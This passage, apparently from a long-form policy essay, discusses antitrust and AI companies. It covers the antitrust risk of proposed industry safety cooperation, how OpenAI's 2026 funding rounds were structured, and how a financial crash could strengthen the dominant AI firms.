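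The Nation article favors making companies responsible for the businesses they control. It proposes new limits on contracts that let one company run another, and stronger liability for the company in control. Under such a rule, Microsoft would have had to loosen its exclusive terms or answer for harm done by OpenAI's products. It might have chosen to supervise OpenAI more closely instead. The article accepts this possibility and says outright ownership would sometimes be better than control without responsibility.

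### Competition and the race

Most of these remedies aim at market power, but a company with no market power can still build something dangerous. More competition could make matters worse, because a developer that pauses to test a model falls behind one that does not. This objection was largely theoretical in 2023, but by September 2026 the leading companies were making it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman promptly endorsed it. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that the three companies had been working together for weeks, and that Amodei wanted the US government to "mediate or at least enable" their cooperation. Their worries about antitrust law made many people suspect that they had another motive.

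Some kinds of cooperation do carry legal risk. Companies can generally share safety research or agree on tests. An agreement among competitors to release fewer or weaker products looks much more like a cartel, and good intentions are a poor defence. An engineers' association once banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978, holding that Congress, not the engineers, had to decide whether competition was harmful.

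Stoller came closest to a reply a week after Yildirim's report, in an episode of the podcast he hosts with the journalist David Dayen. The episode's title is a question about what the AI giants really want, and in their published summary, Dayen and Stoller (2026), in *Organized Money*, answer, "All the money in the world, and absolutely no liability." This is a clear judgement of motive, but it does not address whether competition makes AI more dangerous.

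In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they don't reject safety talks, and they propose a way to structure them until Washington provides leadership. Their distinction between talks and an exemption is sound. If the largest developers agreed privately to slow down, they would decide how fast everyone moves and would profit from keeping newcomers out. Congress could instead order a slowdown, which would bind them all without any exemption.

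That answers the objection only if Congress acts. If it doesn't, the choice is between a race and a private agreement among a few powerful companies, and antimonopoly writers have less to say about which is worse. The Open Markets Institute's confidence that competition policy will make AI serve the public is hard to defend on this point. Utility-style regulation is easier to defend because it has never depended on maximizing the number of competitors.

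### From Microsoft to the money

Stoller's later work on AI focuses more on finance than on Microsoft. In late 2025 Stoller and Dayen, in *The AI Bubble Everyone Wants To Pop*, described data centres paid for through "increasingly arcane financing schemes" despite little revenue. They and a guest, Advait Arun, who had written a paper on data-centre finance, discussed credit default swaps, the contracts that insure lenders against default and became notorious in the crash of 2008. Altman was already answering similar critics. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports that he said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, a day after one of his executives had suggested a role for the government.

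In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round, then the largest private financing in history. Slashdot's *OpenAI Raises $110 Billion in the Largest Private Funding Round Ever* lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chip maker Nvidia, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Stoller supposedly called this "circular financing" in posts that month, but the posts have not been found.

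The phrase was common by then. *Is the Great AI meltdown imminent?* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the Guardian's explanation of an earlier plan, under which Nvidia would give OpenAI huge sums that OpenAI would largely spend on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would then report that spending as sales, although much of the money was originally its own. The Daily Upside also applied the phrase to the February round, but it mistakenly described start-ups financed by their own customers, when Amazon and Nvidia are OpenAI's suppliers.

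Such deals can be sound. Manufacturers have long lent customers money to buy their products, which works if the customer eventually earns enough from other people. But sales can look healthy until the customer fails, and then the supplier loses both the investment and the buyer. Newcomer, a newsletter on venture capital, took the February round as proof that investors remained firmly behind Altman.

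Investors backed Altman, but with conditions. The round closed on 31 March at $122 billion, and SaaStr's *OpenAI’s $122B “VC Round” Is Vendor Deals, Contingent Capital* estimates that ordinary venture investment made up only a fraction of it. According to ppb1701's *Burn It Down*, $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI going public or achieving artificial general intelligence by the end of 2028, while Nvidia and SoftBank pay in instalments. So only $15 billion of the $110 billion announced in February came without a condition or a schedule. The term "circular" fits Nvidia's share and perhaps Amazon's, but it fits SoftBank's less well because SoftBank is mainly an investor.

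These terms also affect whether the nonprofit could dismiss Altman. Firing him before a stock market listing could delay the listing and put Amazon's $35 billion at risk. The directors now have to worry about several large backers that have not yet paid in full, compared with one in 2023.

Stoller was already talking about subsidies and consolidation in June 2023, before the firing, and by the summer of 2026 he was also questioning the technology on his podcast. In August, Dayen and Stoller (2026) asked the AI critic Gary Marcus whether there was real demand for compute, and described the technology as seeming "stuck in the mud". That description was outdated within months, as AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Useful technology can still bankrupt its investors, as the American railways did several times in the nineteenth century.

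In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, uses the example of the railways to link the financing of AI to control of it. He warns that a crash could let the dominant companies absorb their weakened rivals unless regulators act first. American merger law makes this easier, because a buyer can defend an otherwise unlawful takeover by showing that the target was about to fail and had no better offer.
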